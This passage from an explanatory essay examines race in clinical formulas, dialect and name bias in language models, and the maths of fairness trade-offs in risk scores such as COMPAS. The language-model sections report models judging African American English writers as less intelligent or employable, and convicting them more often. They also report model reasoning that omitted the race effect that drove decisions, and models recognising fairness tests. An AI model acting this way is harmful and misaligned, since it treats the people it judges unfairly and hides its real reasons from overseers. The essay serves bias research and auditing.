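The best-known example is a formula that estimates kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, so a high level suggests that they are failing. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* explains that Black Americans had higher average levels, and that researchers conjectured that greater muscle mass was the cause. The formula therefore raised every Black patient's estimated kidney function by about 16 per cent. Oza (2026), in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*, gives a range of 16 to 21 per cent.

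Suppose a patient can join the transplant list when the estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose result would otherwise be 18 gets about 21 and has to wait until their kidneys get worse. Durham reports that about 27,000 of the 92,000 Americans on the kidney list are Black, so even a modest delay affects many people.

Lung tests have a similar problem. A doctor compares the amount of air a patient can blow out with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. If the formula sets a lower expected amount for Black patients, a damaged lung can look normal. Black patients with lung disease were more likely to go undiagnosed. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that in 2023 an American Thoracic Society panel decided that doctors should not consider race when interpreting these tests.

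A race term is also open to objection, however well it fits the data. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* points out that the usual racial categories match genetic ancestry poorly. If muscle is what raises creatinine, a correction based on race will be wrong for both a muscular white patient and a slight Black patient.

Dropping the race term does not make the estimate right, however. If Black patients have higher creatinine than other patients with the same kidney function, for whatever reason, a formula without race will on average underestimate their kidney function. That gets patients onto a transplant list sooner, but it could also lead a doctor to reduce a drug dose unnecessarily. A lower lung function result could likewise bring earlier treatment for lung disease, or lead a surgeon to judge a patient too weak for a cancer operation.

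### The case for race terms when the data are worse

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, argue for keeping race in some formulas. They studied bowel cancer among 53,805 Black and 24,031 white adults, most recruited through community health centres in the American South. A family history of bowel cancer is a known risk factor. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history (5.9 per cent against 8.4 per cent) and more likely not to know whether they had one, even though they developed the disease slightly more often.

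The researchers built two models to predict the ten-year risk of bowel cancer. Both used age, sex, lifestyle, past screening and family history. One also used race, both as a predictor in its own right and to adjust the weight given to family history.

| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of cancer if family history reported, relative to the odds if not: white participants | 1.26 | 1.80 |
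| The same, for Black participants | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| AUC, white participants | 0.612 | 0.613 |
| AUC, Black participants | 0.608 | 0.611 |
| Black share of the half with the highest predicted risk | 66.1% | 74.4% |

The race-blind model shows the New Orleans problem in real data. It gives family history a single weight, which is too low for white participants and too high for Black participants. It also underestimated Black participants' risk overall, and adding race corrected most of this. A clinic that offered extra screening to the half of patients with the highest predicted risk would therefore reach more Black patients if its model used race, which is the opposite of the effect in the kidney case.

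Zink and colleagues attribute much of the difference in how well family history predicts cancer to poorer records. Unreported relatives alone cannot explain it. Suppose 10 per cent of people have an affected relative, and their risk is 2.2 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for everyone else. If half of them, chosen at random, fail to report it, the risk among people with no reported history rises only to 1.25 per cent, so people who report a history still have about 1.8 times the risk of those who don't. False reports, such as naming the wrong type of cancer, would weaken the link much more. Family history remained less predictive for Black participants when the researchers tried several ways of coding the answers and accounted for education, income and insurance.

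Family history probably explains little of the rise from 66.1 to 74.4 per cent, since only about one participant in 15 reported any. Most of the rise must come from the general term for race, which gave Black participants without a reported history 38 per cent higher odds of cancer. Zink and colleagues think this reflects unequal screening, access to care and environment, among other causes. If so, race is a proxy for unmeasured conditions, and the term may not suit other places, as in the missed-appointments example. Zink and colleagues also warn that a race term may not help if it makes a model fit chance patterns in a small sample, or if the label is biased.

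The kidney and bowel cancer results are compatible. The race term in the kidney formula made Black patients look healthier based on a guess about muscle, which delayed their care. The race term in the cancer model made predictions match the cancers that people later developed, and would bring more Black patients in for screening. A hospital deciding whether to remove race from a formula needs to check the formula against a well-measured outcome and find out how a higher or lower result affects the patient. It needs race less where it can measure the cause directly, for instance by asking about family history more carefully.

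### What happened after hospitals removed race

In 2021 two professional organisations helped develop a formula for estimating kidney function that does not use race, and laboratories began to phase out the old one in 2022. The body that runs the American transplant system also ordered hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old formula had delayed. The journalist Nancy Lapid reported in March 2026 that 21,119 Black patients had moved up the waiting lists by June 2025. The correction led to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates, with no significant change for other patients.

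That is good evidence that the old formula had delayed transplants and that hospitals could undo some of the harm. But the extra transplants came from crediting patients with lost time, so the figure doesn't show how the new formula affects people whose kidney disease began after the change. It also doesn't cover drug doses or other decisions that depend on the same estimate. One of the researchers Lapid quotes says Black patients still do not receive transplants equitably.

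Health systems have adopted the race-free kidney equation more slowly than the official timetable suggests. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) describes uptake as uneven. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (KFF, 2026) notes that more medical specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools in general.

The transplant programmes could correct the waiting times only because they knew which patients were Black. The transplant researchers warn that recent efforts to stop collecting race and ethnicity in the national kidney database would make it much harder to monitor the remaining inequities.

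## Racial associations learned from text by language models

Lenders, courts and hospitals train their models on records of individual people. A language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from text, mostly collected from the web. That text has no data fields for each person's race or what happened to them, but writers use some words more often with certain names, dialects and places, and the model learns those patterns.

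### How word patterns become judgements about people

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage. The label is the word the writer used. As with the lender's scores, the error is smallest when the predictions match the frequencies in the data. Suppose that in a hypothetical collection of text, "aggressive" follows "Jamal is" 30 times in 1,000 and "Greg is" 10 times in 1,000. A model that fits the text well will give "aggressive" a probability of 3 per cent after the first name and 1 per cent after the second. Those predictions are accurate about what people write, but nothing in the training compares them with how any Jamal or Greg behaves.

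The model also extends these racial associations to new cases. It turns each word into a long list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. A rare name can therefore pick up the associations of more common names like it.

Most chatbots then go through preference training. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model until its answers score well. This can greatly change the model's answers in situations like those the raters saw. If raters reject insults whenever a question mentions Black people, the model will learn to avoid insults when answering such questions. But it may learn nothing about how to treat someone who never mentions race but writes in a dialect that many Black Americans speak.

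### Filters, toxicity labels and African American English

African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar. For instance, "He be working" means he works regularly. More than 30 million people speak it, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026).

C4, a large web corpus used to train language models, excludes every page that contained any word from a blocklist originally compiled to keep obscene words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes a spelling of a racial slur that some Black speakers use casually among themselves. Because the filter ignores context, it can remove a friendly conversation that uses the word and keep a politely worded insult. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined whether the filter disproportionately removed pages that mention minorities or were probably written in non-white dialects.

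In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas and colleagues looked for African American English in 12 training corpora. According to Haq and Saldías's summary of the results in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), it made up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of documents in major datasets, and automated quality and toxicity filters removed it disproportionately.

Toxicity filters learn from examples that people have labelled offensive or harmless, so if those people misread a dialect, the filter will repeat their mistakes. Sap and colleagues documented dialect bias in toxic language detection in 2019. Reward models can have a similar bias. Haq and Saldías cite work by Mire and colleagues in which reward models were about 4 per cent less accurate on African American English and often scored it below mainstream white English. Preference training with such a reward model would make a chatbot less likely to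 use the dialect.

### The matched-guise experiments

Sociolinguists have long studied prejudice about speech by playing recordings in two dialects and asking listeners to describe the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this "matched guise" method to text in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave language models a tweet such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or the same thought in Standard American English, and asked what the writer was like without mentioning race.

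A typical prompt was "a person who says [tweet] tends to be", and the researchers measured the probability the model gave to each of a list of adjectives as the next word. For paired tweets, an adjective's association with the dialect is the average of

log [P(adjective | African American English) / P(adjective | Standard English)].

If a model gave "lazy" a probability of 0.6 per cent after one version and 0.3 per cent after the other, the ratio would be 2 and its logarithm about 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference.

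The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into Standard English. They also used 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect, because people who speak differently also tend to write about different things. They tested 12 versions of five models (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), using adjectives from studies that had asked Americans about racial stereotypes since 1933. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly associated with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five for African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 studies. Overall, the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any those studies had recorded from people. When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the models gave much more favourable adjectives, such as "brilliant".

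Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to match writers to 84 occupations. The models were less likely to match writers of African American English with jobs in general, and the jobs they least associated with these writers, such as professor, psychologist and economist, mostly require a degree. The jobs they most associated with these writers included cook, soldier and guard.

In two imaginary trials, the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted in 68.7 per cent of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in Standard English. When the defendant's guilt of first-degree murder was given, they chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7 and 22.8 per cent of cases respectively. These results show that dialect alone can change a decision to which it is irrelevant, but they do not estimate how a real legal tool would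 behave, because courts do not decide cases on a tweet alone.

Tests with other dialects, including Appalachian English, and with text containing random errors showed that a general bias against dialects or unusual spelling could not adequately explain the results. Texts with more features of African American English also produced stronger stereotypes.

To study the effect of preference training, they compared GPT-3, which had none, with its successor GPT-3.5. The table gives the average favourability, on a scale from −2 to 2, of the adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans or with the dialect.

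| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt: the prompt names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert: the prompt contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Hofmann and colleagues are right that preference training widened the gap between overt and covert stereotypes. It widened because the overt stereotypes improved greatly, while the change in the covert ones was too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison involves only one pair of models, which may have differed in ways other than preference training.

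One explanation for language models' prejudice against speakers of African American English is that developers know about open racism and remove it, both when they filter text and when they collect human preferences, but few look for prejudice about dialect. The web is full of such prejudice, including parodies of Black speech. Larger models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

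### Dialect tests on newer models

Later research supports the basic finding. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, short texts in both dialects and asked yes-or-no questions about them.

| The model answers that the text or writer is | Change in "yes" answers with African American English | Models with a change in this direction |
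|---|---|---|
| Professional in tone | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

The first row may partly reflect a convention about what counts as professional writing, which a model's output could describe without implying that the convention is right. That explanation is much weaker for intelligence. The experiment used only 15 introductions and 20 messages, which Törnberg converted into dialect by applying a list of grammatical features. Using many of these features close together could exaggerate the effect, although earlier researchers found that artificial dialect tends to understate it.

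Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs of real tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. They had three models rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The Standard English versions got better ratings, and the gap was larger when a model was given both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, it grew by about half on average. Employers who use a model to rank applicants against one another may therefore get more biased results than those who use it to score each applicant separately.

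The side-by-side gap often became even larger when the prompt stated which dialect each tweet was in. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting the earlier finding that overt prejudice is milder. Both results may be right, because Hofmann and colleagues had named a group of people, while this prompt named a dialect. A model could have learned to praise African Americans when asked about them and still rate their dialect poorly when the prompt identifies it.

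Other tests measured what models write. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, six models mostly continued tweets in Standard English even when the tweets began in dialect. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered this switch most strongly. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models asked to write in the dialect underused its grammar and still expressed stereotyped ideas about Black people's upbringing, though in extremely positive terms. This is roughly what one would expect if preference training had changed the tone but not the associations.

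None of these studies repeated the hypothetical criminal trials, so the figures on convictions and death sentences still come from GPT-4 and older models. The evidence that dialect affects models' judgements of character and employability now includes models tested in early 2026.

### Hiring audits that point in opposite directions

In one audit that sent about 83,000 invented job applications to large American companies, distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Researchers now run the same kind of test on language models, with conflicting results.

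Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, showed 14 models real job advertisements with pairs of invented candidates who differed only in name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, deciding for each candidate whether to offer an interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Every model released from 2024 onwards either had no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 percentage points. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations, but GPT-3.5 is the only model they tested from before 2024.

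Some small models from 2024 show the opposite pattern. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2B invented university applications with a name, grades and a few other facts. The model admitted 26 per cent more white than Black applicants. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B hired 60 per cent more Asian than white applicants.

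Grouping all Black candidates together can also hide a disparity. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a study in which An and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on more than 360,000 résumés and found that the models scored Black men too low and Black women too high. Averaging the scores of the two groups might have hidden most of this bias.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found the largest gaps in favour of Black candidates. They used real résumés from information technology, changed the names, and always included an instruction not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero. They grew when the prompt included details an employer might add, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.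 With details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points, and the largest gap across all the tests was 12 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, but came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. The researchers read one model's explanations for 63 résumés on which its decision had changed with the candidate's race or sex, and none mentioned either.

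The most recent of these audits, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency care. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Models rated Black-named job candidates 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, and the gap in shortlisting was no more than about half a percentage point.

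### What could produce each result

Pretraining alone would tend to produce a gap in favour of white names, because the model imitates human writing, which describes Black people less favourably. GPT-3.5 had been through preference training, but perhaps too little of it concerned hiring to remove the gap.

Törnberg suggests that models favour Black names in hiring because developers overcorrected. The best-known test of racial bias compares responses to the same résumé under the names "Emily" and "Lakisha". Anyone can run it, so developers have a strong reason to train against unequal treatment there. They may have gone too far on that test and left other biases alone. In Törnberg's data, all 19 models rated people with Black names slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average, but 18 rated them less self-disciplined. The same models penalised African American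 English by 31 points on hireability. These results fit the explanation well, but developers have not published the training data that would confirm it.

Prompts also affect measured bias. An instruction not to discriminate draws attention to race, and its effect is hard to predict. Such an instruction raised Gemma's measured bias in hiring from 8.6 to 20.3 on a scale that runs to 50. The instructions may therefore have contributed to the large gaps that Karvonen and Marks found. They cannot be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues used no such instruction and still found small gaps in the same direction. Karvonen and Marks suspected that diversity language from Meta's careers page caused the gap, but it persisted after they removed that language from the prompt.

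Context can also change the size of a gap without changing the underlying association. If a name raises the odds of a "yes" by a quarter, a candidate with an even chance goes from 50 to about 56 per cent, while one almost certain of an interview goes from 98 to only 98.4 per cent. A prompt that makes more candidates borderline will therefore reveal more bias. This does not explain why Vohra and Ravikiran found hardly any difference between names, since their models shortlisted 56 per cent of candidates. Their models were newer and their prompts shorter, and nobody has yet run the realistic prompts on these newer models to find out which difference matters.

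### Medical advice

Doctors in the United States have often given Black patients less pain relief than white patients, and an early test found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 made unequal treatment recommendations. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 newer models for this problem, some in several configurations. They used 56 cases and assigned each patient one of eight combinations of race and sex, either stated outright or implied by a name.

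In the larger of two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction, and every difference in rated pain was smaller than one point out of ten. But for strong painkillers, the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race. The same white man received the high opioid dose in 6 to 93 per cent of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

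Other medical tests have found racial differences. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment when the patient was labelled Black. This is a different problem from undertreated pain, because more care is not always better. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, calls demographic bias pervasive. It reports, for example, that GPT-3.5 predicted death for 56.5 per cent of white patients and up to 62.3 per cent of Black patients.

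Language models can also learn outdated medical beliefs about race from text. In 2023, Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions about race-based medical misconceptions, and every model repeated some debunked claims.

Some of the conflict probably comes from noise. Young and Matthews cite an experiment in which a clinical model changed its decision in 8.7 per cent of cases when researchers ran the same prompt again, and in 17.9 per cent of cases about controlled drugs. An audit that changes the patient's race and counts how many answers change will therefore find many changes even if race has no effect. Researchers also need to measure how often the answer changes when the prompt stays the same.

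### What a changed name can show

If two résumés differ only in the name and a language model's answers reliably differ, the name caused the difference. This is good evidence of direct discrimination. But like ordinary hiring audits, the test misses systemic discrimination because it keeps the rest of the résumé the same.

A name also conveys more than race. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) uses survey ratings in which Americans judged Hispanic names to be much more foreign than white ones, somewhat more working-class and less Republican. If a model treats the names differently, any of these associations could be the reason. The model may also not infer the race the researcher intended. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) added names, affiliations and other cues to 2,484 résumés, making twelve versions of each, and asked four models to guess the applicant's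 group in 504 of these versions. The models almost always recognised the Black versions but identified the white ones as white only 8 per cent of the time, usually answering that they could not tell. Such an audit therefore compares Black applicants with applicants whose race the models usually cannot identify. In the main experiment, salary estimates differed less consistently by race than by sex.

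Different cues to a user's race can lead to opposite conclusions about a model's bias. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and law. They signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an outright statement. Names produced almost no gap between Black and white users, while dialect and outright statements often did. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, the direction of the gap depended on the cue.

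A model may also recognise that it is being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications under four names and asked what the request was for, 89 per cent of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. The models ranked these candidates equally, but they did the same when only a hobby differed, so the ties do not prove that they were hiding a preference. The researchers therefore also compared candidates of varying quality, which the models rarely described as a test. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any racial difference they measured. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that software for ranking applicants could react as strongly to unrelated edits as to changes in a candidate's apparent race or sex, which suggests that some apparent bias is general instability.

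### Editing a model's internal representations

Because instructions are unreliable, some researchers change the model's internal calculations. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for Black and for white people in a set of artificial examples, and used the difference between the averages as a "race direction", u. They then replaced each activation v with

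v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u is the activation's position along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If white applicants average 3 on this direction and Black applicants average 1, the edit moves everyone to 2 and leaves all other directions alone.

On four open models, this reduced the gap in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It worked for different companies and when the models were told to select only the top candidates. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college, which the artificial examples had not included. The models lost some general ability, with scores on a standard knowledge test falling by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

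Nguyen and Tan were less successful. They searched for a larger set of directions that represented race in Gemma, and averaging these across applicants cut its bias by 37 to 57 per cent. An edit learned from university admissions also helped with hiring, but it could fail when they reworded the admissions prompt or stated the applicant's race. This suggests the model represented race differently in each case. They used much smaller models and a different method, so it is unclear why only one edit carried over.

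Attempts to correct dialect bias have had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the same trait ratings to both dialect versions of a tweet. This narrowed the gap for about half of the traits but widened it for others, and the benefit was less reliable when the model compared tweets side by side. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that adding a "dialect direction" to models' activations made them continue a text in its own dialect more often. The improvement was about twice that of the best alternative. The test tweets were not used to define the direction, but they came from the same collection as the tweets that were.

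An employer needs access to a model's internals to make such edits, and the companies behind the leading commercial models do not give their customers that access. Karvonen and Marks tested their edit on names and colleges, using résumés from a single industry and mostly without detailed job descriptions. No one has tested whether it would also reduce the penalty for writing in African American English, which is much larger than the gaps between names.

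## Equalising predictions when recorded rates differ

A developer can also adjust a model's outputs, without changing the model itself, until some rate is equal across racial groups. People have argued over which rates should be equal since the 2016 dispute about COMPAS. When police rearrest one group more often, it is mathematically impossible for any realistic score to pass every test of equality at once.

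### The dispute over COMPAS

Judges in Broward County, Florida, received COMPAS scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The software labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores with arrests over the next two years and treated any score above 4 as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
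|---|---|---|
| Flagged, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged defendants arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the tool biased because of the two error rates. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, pointed to the last row and replied that a flag meant about the same chance of rearrest for either race. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy the judges who use the scores, but looked very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

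The choice of threshold does not explain the gap. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more as flags, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives. The reporters also estimated that, after allowing for age, sex, past crimes and later arrests, Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to be flagged. This estimate is weaker evidence of bias because it left out the answers to a questionnaire that COMPAS also uses.

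The reporters made a mistake in building their dataset that inflated the share of defendants who were arrested again. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the correct two-year rate at 36.2 per cent instead of 45.1. The error rates hardly change, because each is calculated only among people who were arrested again or only among people who were not. But a flag becomes less reliable: with the corrected rate and the reporters' overall error rates, about 52 per cent of flagged defendants would have been arrested again, not 61.

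### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an identity that explains the conflict. Let p be the base rate, FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV the share of flagged people who have the event. Among N people, pN have the event, and the score flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each of these correct flags there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the false flags by the (1 − p)N people without the event gives

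FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, and a model has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 60 per cent and a false negative rate (FNR) of 40 per cent in both.

- In the first group, 500 people have the event and the score flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60 per cent of all flags, so there are 200 false flags among 500 people without the event, a rate of 40 per cent.
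- In the second group, 300 people have the event and the score flags 180 of them. That implies 120 false flags among 700 people, or 17 per cent.

No adjustment to the score can equalise all three measures while the base rates differ. If COMPAS had had a PPV of 60 per cent and a false negative rate of 37 per cent for both races, the base rates in the reporters' data would still have produced false positive rates of about 44 per cent for Black defendants and 27 per cent for white defendants.

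The identity holds whatever caused the base rates to differ, including unequal policing. The result affects defendants even if nobody intended it. Suppose a court added 12 months to the sentence of every flagged defendant. Among defendants who would not be arrested again, Black defendants would serve an average of 5.4 extra months and white defendants 2.8.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They considered three conditions:

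- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who have the event get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the event get the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. To see why, let s₁ be the average score of people with the event and s₀ the average score of people without it. A group's average score is p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀, and calibration makes this equal to p, so

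(1 − p) × s₀ = p × (1 − s₁).

If both groups have the same s₀ and s₁ but different values of p, the equation can hold for both only when s₀ is 0 and s₁ is 1, which means prediction is perfect. The lender's score is calibrated but imperfect, and the base rates are 20 per cent in group A and 40 per cent in group B, so the average scores differ. People who default have an average score of 0.40 in group A and 0.55 in group B, and people who repay have an average score of 0.15 in group A and 0.30 in group B.

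Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to estimates made by judges as well as by computers.

Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but they do not guarantee that a useful score will meet them. Giving everyone the same score would meet them, but a court could not use that score to distinguish high-risk defendants from low-risk ones. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of two groups with the same average risk, one of which has more people at the high end. If a court applies a single threshold to both groups, it detains more of that group and also produces more false positives in it.

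### Three ways to equalise outputs

Developers can intervene before, during or after training.

Developers can reweight the data before training. In the lender's records, 80 of group A's 100 members repaid their loans, compared with 60 of group B's 100. Counting each of B's repaid loans 2⅔ times lowers B's default rate in the weighted data from 40 to 20 per cent, the same as A's. A model that can tell the groups apart will then give a member of B with a missed payment a score of 0.36 instead of 0.60.

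Developers can add a constraint during training so that the algorithm minimises average error only among rules that give the groups equal rates on some measure. They commonly do this by adding a penalty to the error, such as λ times the gap between the groups, and raising λ until the gap is small enough.

After training, developers can leave the scores alone and set a different threshold for each group. The lender's score has only two values, so the lender would also need a lottery to choose among people with the same score. To cut B's false positive rate from 40 per cent to A's 10, it could refuse only 15 of the 60 members of B with a missed payment. It would then lend to 45 more people, of whom 18 would repay and 27 would default. At the six-to-one cost ratio, it would gain 18 units and lose 162. B's false negative rate would rise from 10 to 77.5 per cent, against 40 per cent in A, so the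 gap in false negative rates would reverse and widen.

### What equal rates cost

Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured the loss from equalising predictions in decisions about whom to detain before trial. They valued a rule by the violent crimes it prevents, minus a penalty c for each person it detains. Detaining someone is worthwhile only if that person's risk is above c, so the best rule has one threshold for everybody. They proved that if the rule must also detain equal shares of each race, or have equal false positive rates across races, the best rule generally needs a separate threshold for each race.

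They then trained a model that did not use race on 3,377 Broward County defendants to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, and compared rules that each detained 30 per cent of defendants. The rule that applied a single risk threshold to everyone detained 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants. Its false positive rates were 32 per cent for Black defendants and 14 per cent for white defendants.

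| What the rule must equalise | Share of detainees below the single threshold | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| False positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

(Mayson quotes the 7 per cent rise but pairs it with 17 per cent of detainees being low risk, a figure that belongs to equal detention rates.)

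These drawbacks are substantial, but they depend on the set-up. "Violent crime" here means arrest for it, which may be a poor measure of offending. And because every rule had to detain 30 per cent of defendants, releasing each high-risk Black defendant meant detaining someone at lower risk. A county could instead lower the Black false positive rate by releasing more Black defendants without detaining anyone else. Crime would rise further, but fewer people would be in jail. The researchers' table does not estimate the effects of that option.

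Mayson also reports results from the criminologist Richard Berk's study of juvenile offenders, in which 14 per cent of Black youths and 4 per cent of white youths were arrested again for violence. The flagged shares in the last row below can be calculated from the other figures.

| Forecasting rule | Flagged: Black | Flagged: white | False positive rate: Black | False positive rate: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
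| Most accurate overall | 33% | 17% | 28% | 16% |
| Equal ratio of false positives to false negatives | 29% | 10% | 22% | 8% |
| Equal share flagged | about 10% | about 11% | 4% | 9% |

Correcting one kind of inequality can make others worse. Equalising the ratio of false positives to false negatives widened the racial gap in the share of people flagged from 16 to 19 percentage points, and the gap in false positive rates from 12 to 14. Flagging equal shares of each racial group led the algorithm to miss 50 per cent of Black rearrests and 40 per cent of white ones.

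Mayson uses such figures to argue that equalising outputs is unlikely to reduce the overall burden on Black communities. She illustrates this with Berk's base rates, giving both groups a false positive rate of 10 per cent and a false negative rate of 80 per cent. The result is 198 mistakes per 1,000 Black youths (86 false flags and 112 missed rearrests) and 128 per 1,000 white youths (96 and 32). If most victims of a crime are of the same race as the offender, the harm from missed rearrests falls mainly on Black communities.

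The example proves that equal error rates can leave unequal numbers of mistakes. It does not show that equalising the rates increased the number of mistakes, because it includes no unconstrained rule for comparison. It also treats a missed rearrest and a wrongly flagged teenager as equally bad.

Berk's own results partly support the opposite conclusion. The most accurate rule wrongly flagged about 240 of every 1,000 Black youths, while the rule with equal shares wrongly flagged about 35. Missed rearrests rose from roughly 50 to 70 per 1,000, though the 50 is uncertain because it comes from rounded percentages. Many people would consider this a good trade-off. However, the rule with equal shares also flagged far fewer Black youths overall, so much of the improvement came from leniency, which a court could choose without equalising anything.

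### Whether error rates measure fairness

Mayson has a deeper objection to equal error rates. She argues that to treat people equally, an institution must decide what makes them alike for its purposes, and that in risk assessment this must be their risk. Equalising false positive rates instead means comparing people who are not later arrested, and nobody knows who they are when the court decides. She calls it "nonsensical" to base a prediction on an outcome that is still unknown.

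This is a good argument against using outcomes to score individuals, but a weaker one against using them to check a tool afterwards. Mayson accepts calibration as a test, and testing calibration also involves comparing predictions with outcomes that nobody knew when the predictions were made.

The philosopher Deborah Hellman defends the use of error rates to measure fairness in a 2020 *Virginia Law Review* article. As Mayson notes, Hellman distinguishes algorithms that tell people what to believe from those that tell them what to do. Calibration concerns belief, because it means that a score of 7 supports the same expectation about a Black defendant as about a white one. But fairness usually concerns actions, and an action such as detention involves a choice between two kinds of mistake. Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. A racial difference in this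 ratio is a reason to suspect unfairness, though it is not unfair in itself.

In the COMPAS data, there were about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants, and 0.76 among white defendants. Hellman's test would prompt a court to ask why it accepts more wrongful flags per missed rearrest for Black defendants. Different base rates might fully explain the gap, or the score might rely on poor data about one group. The ratio is not enough to determine which explanation is correct, and Berk's results are a reason not to simply force it to be equal.

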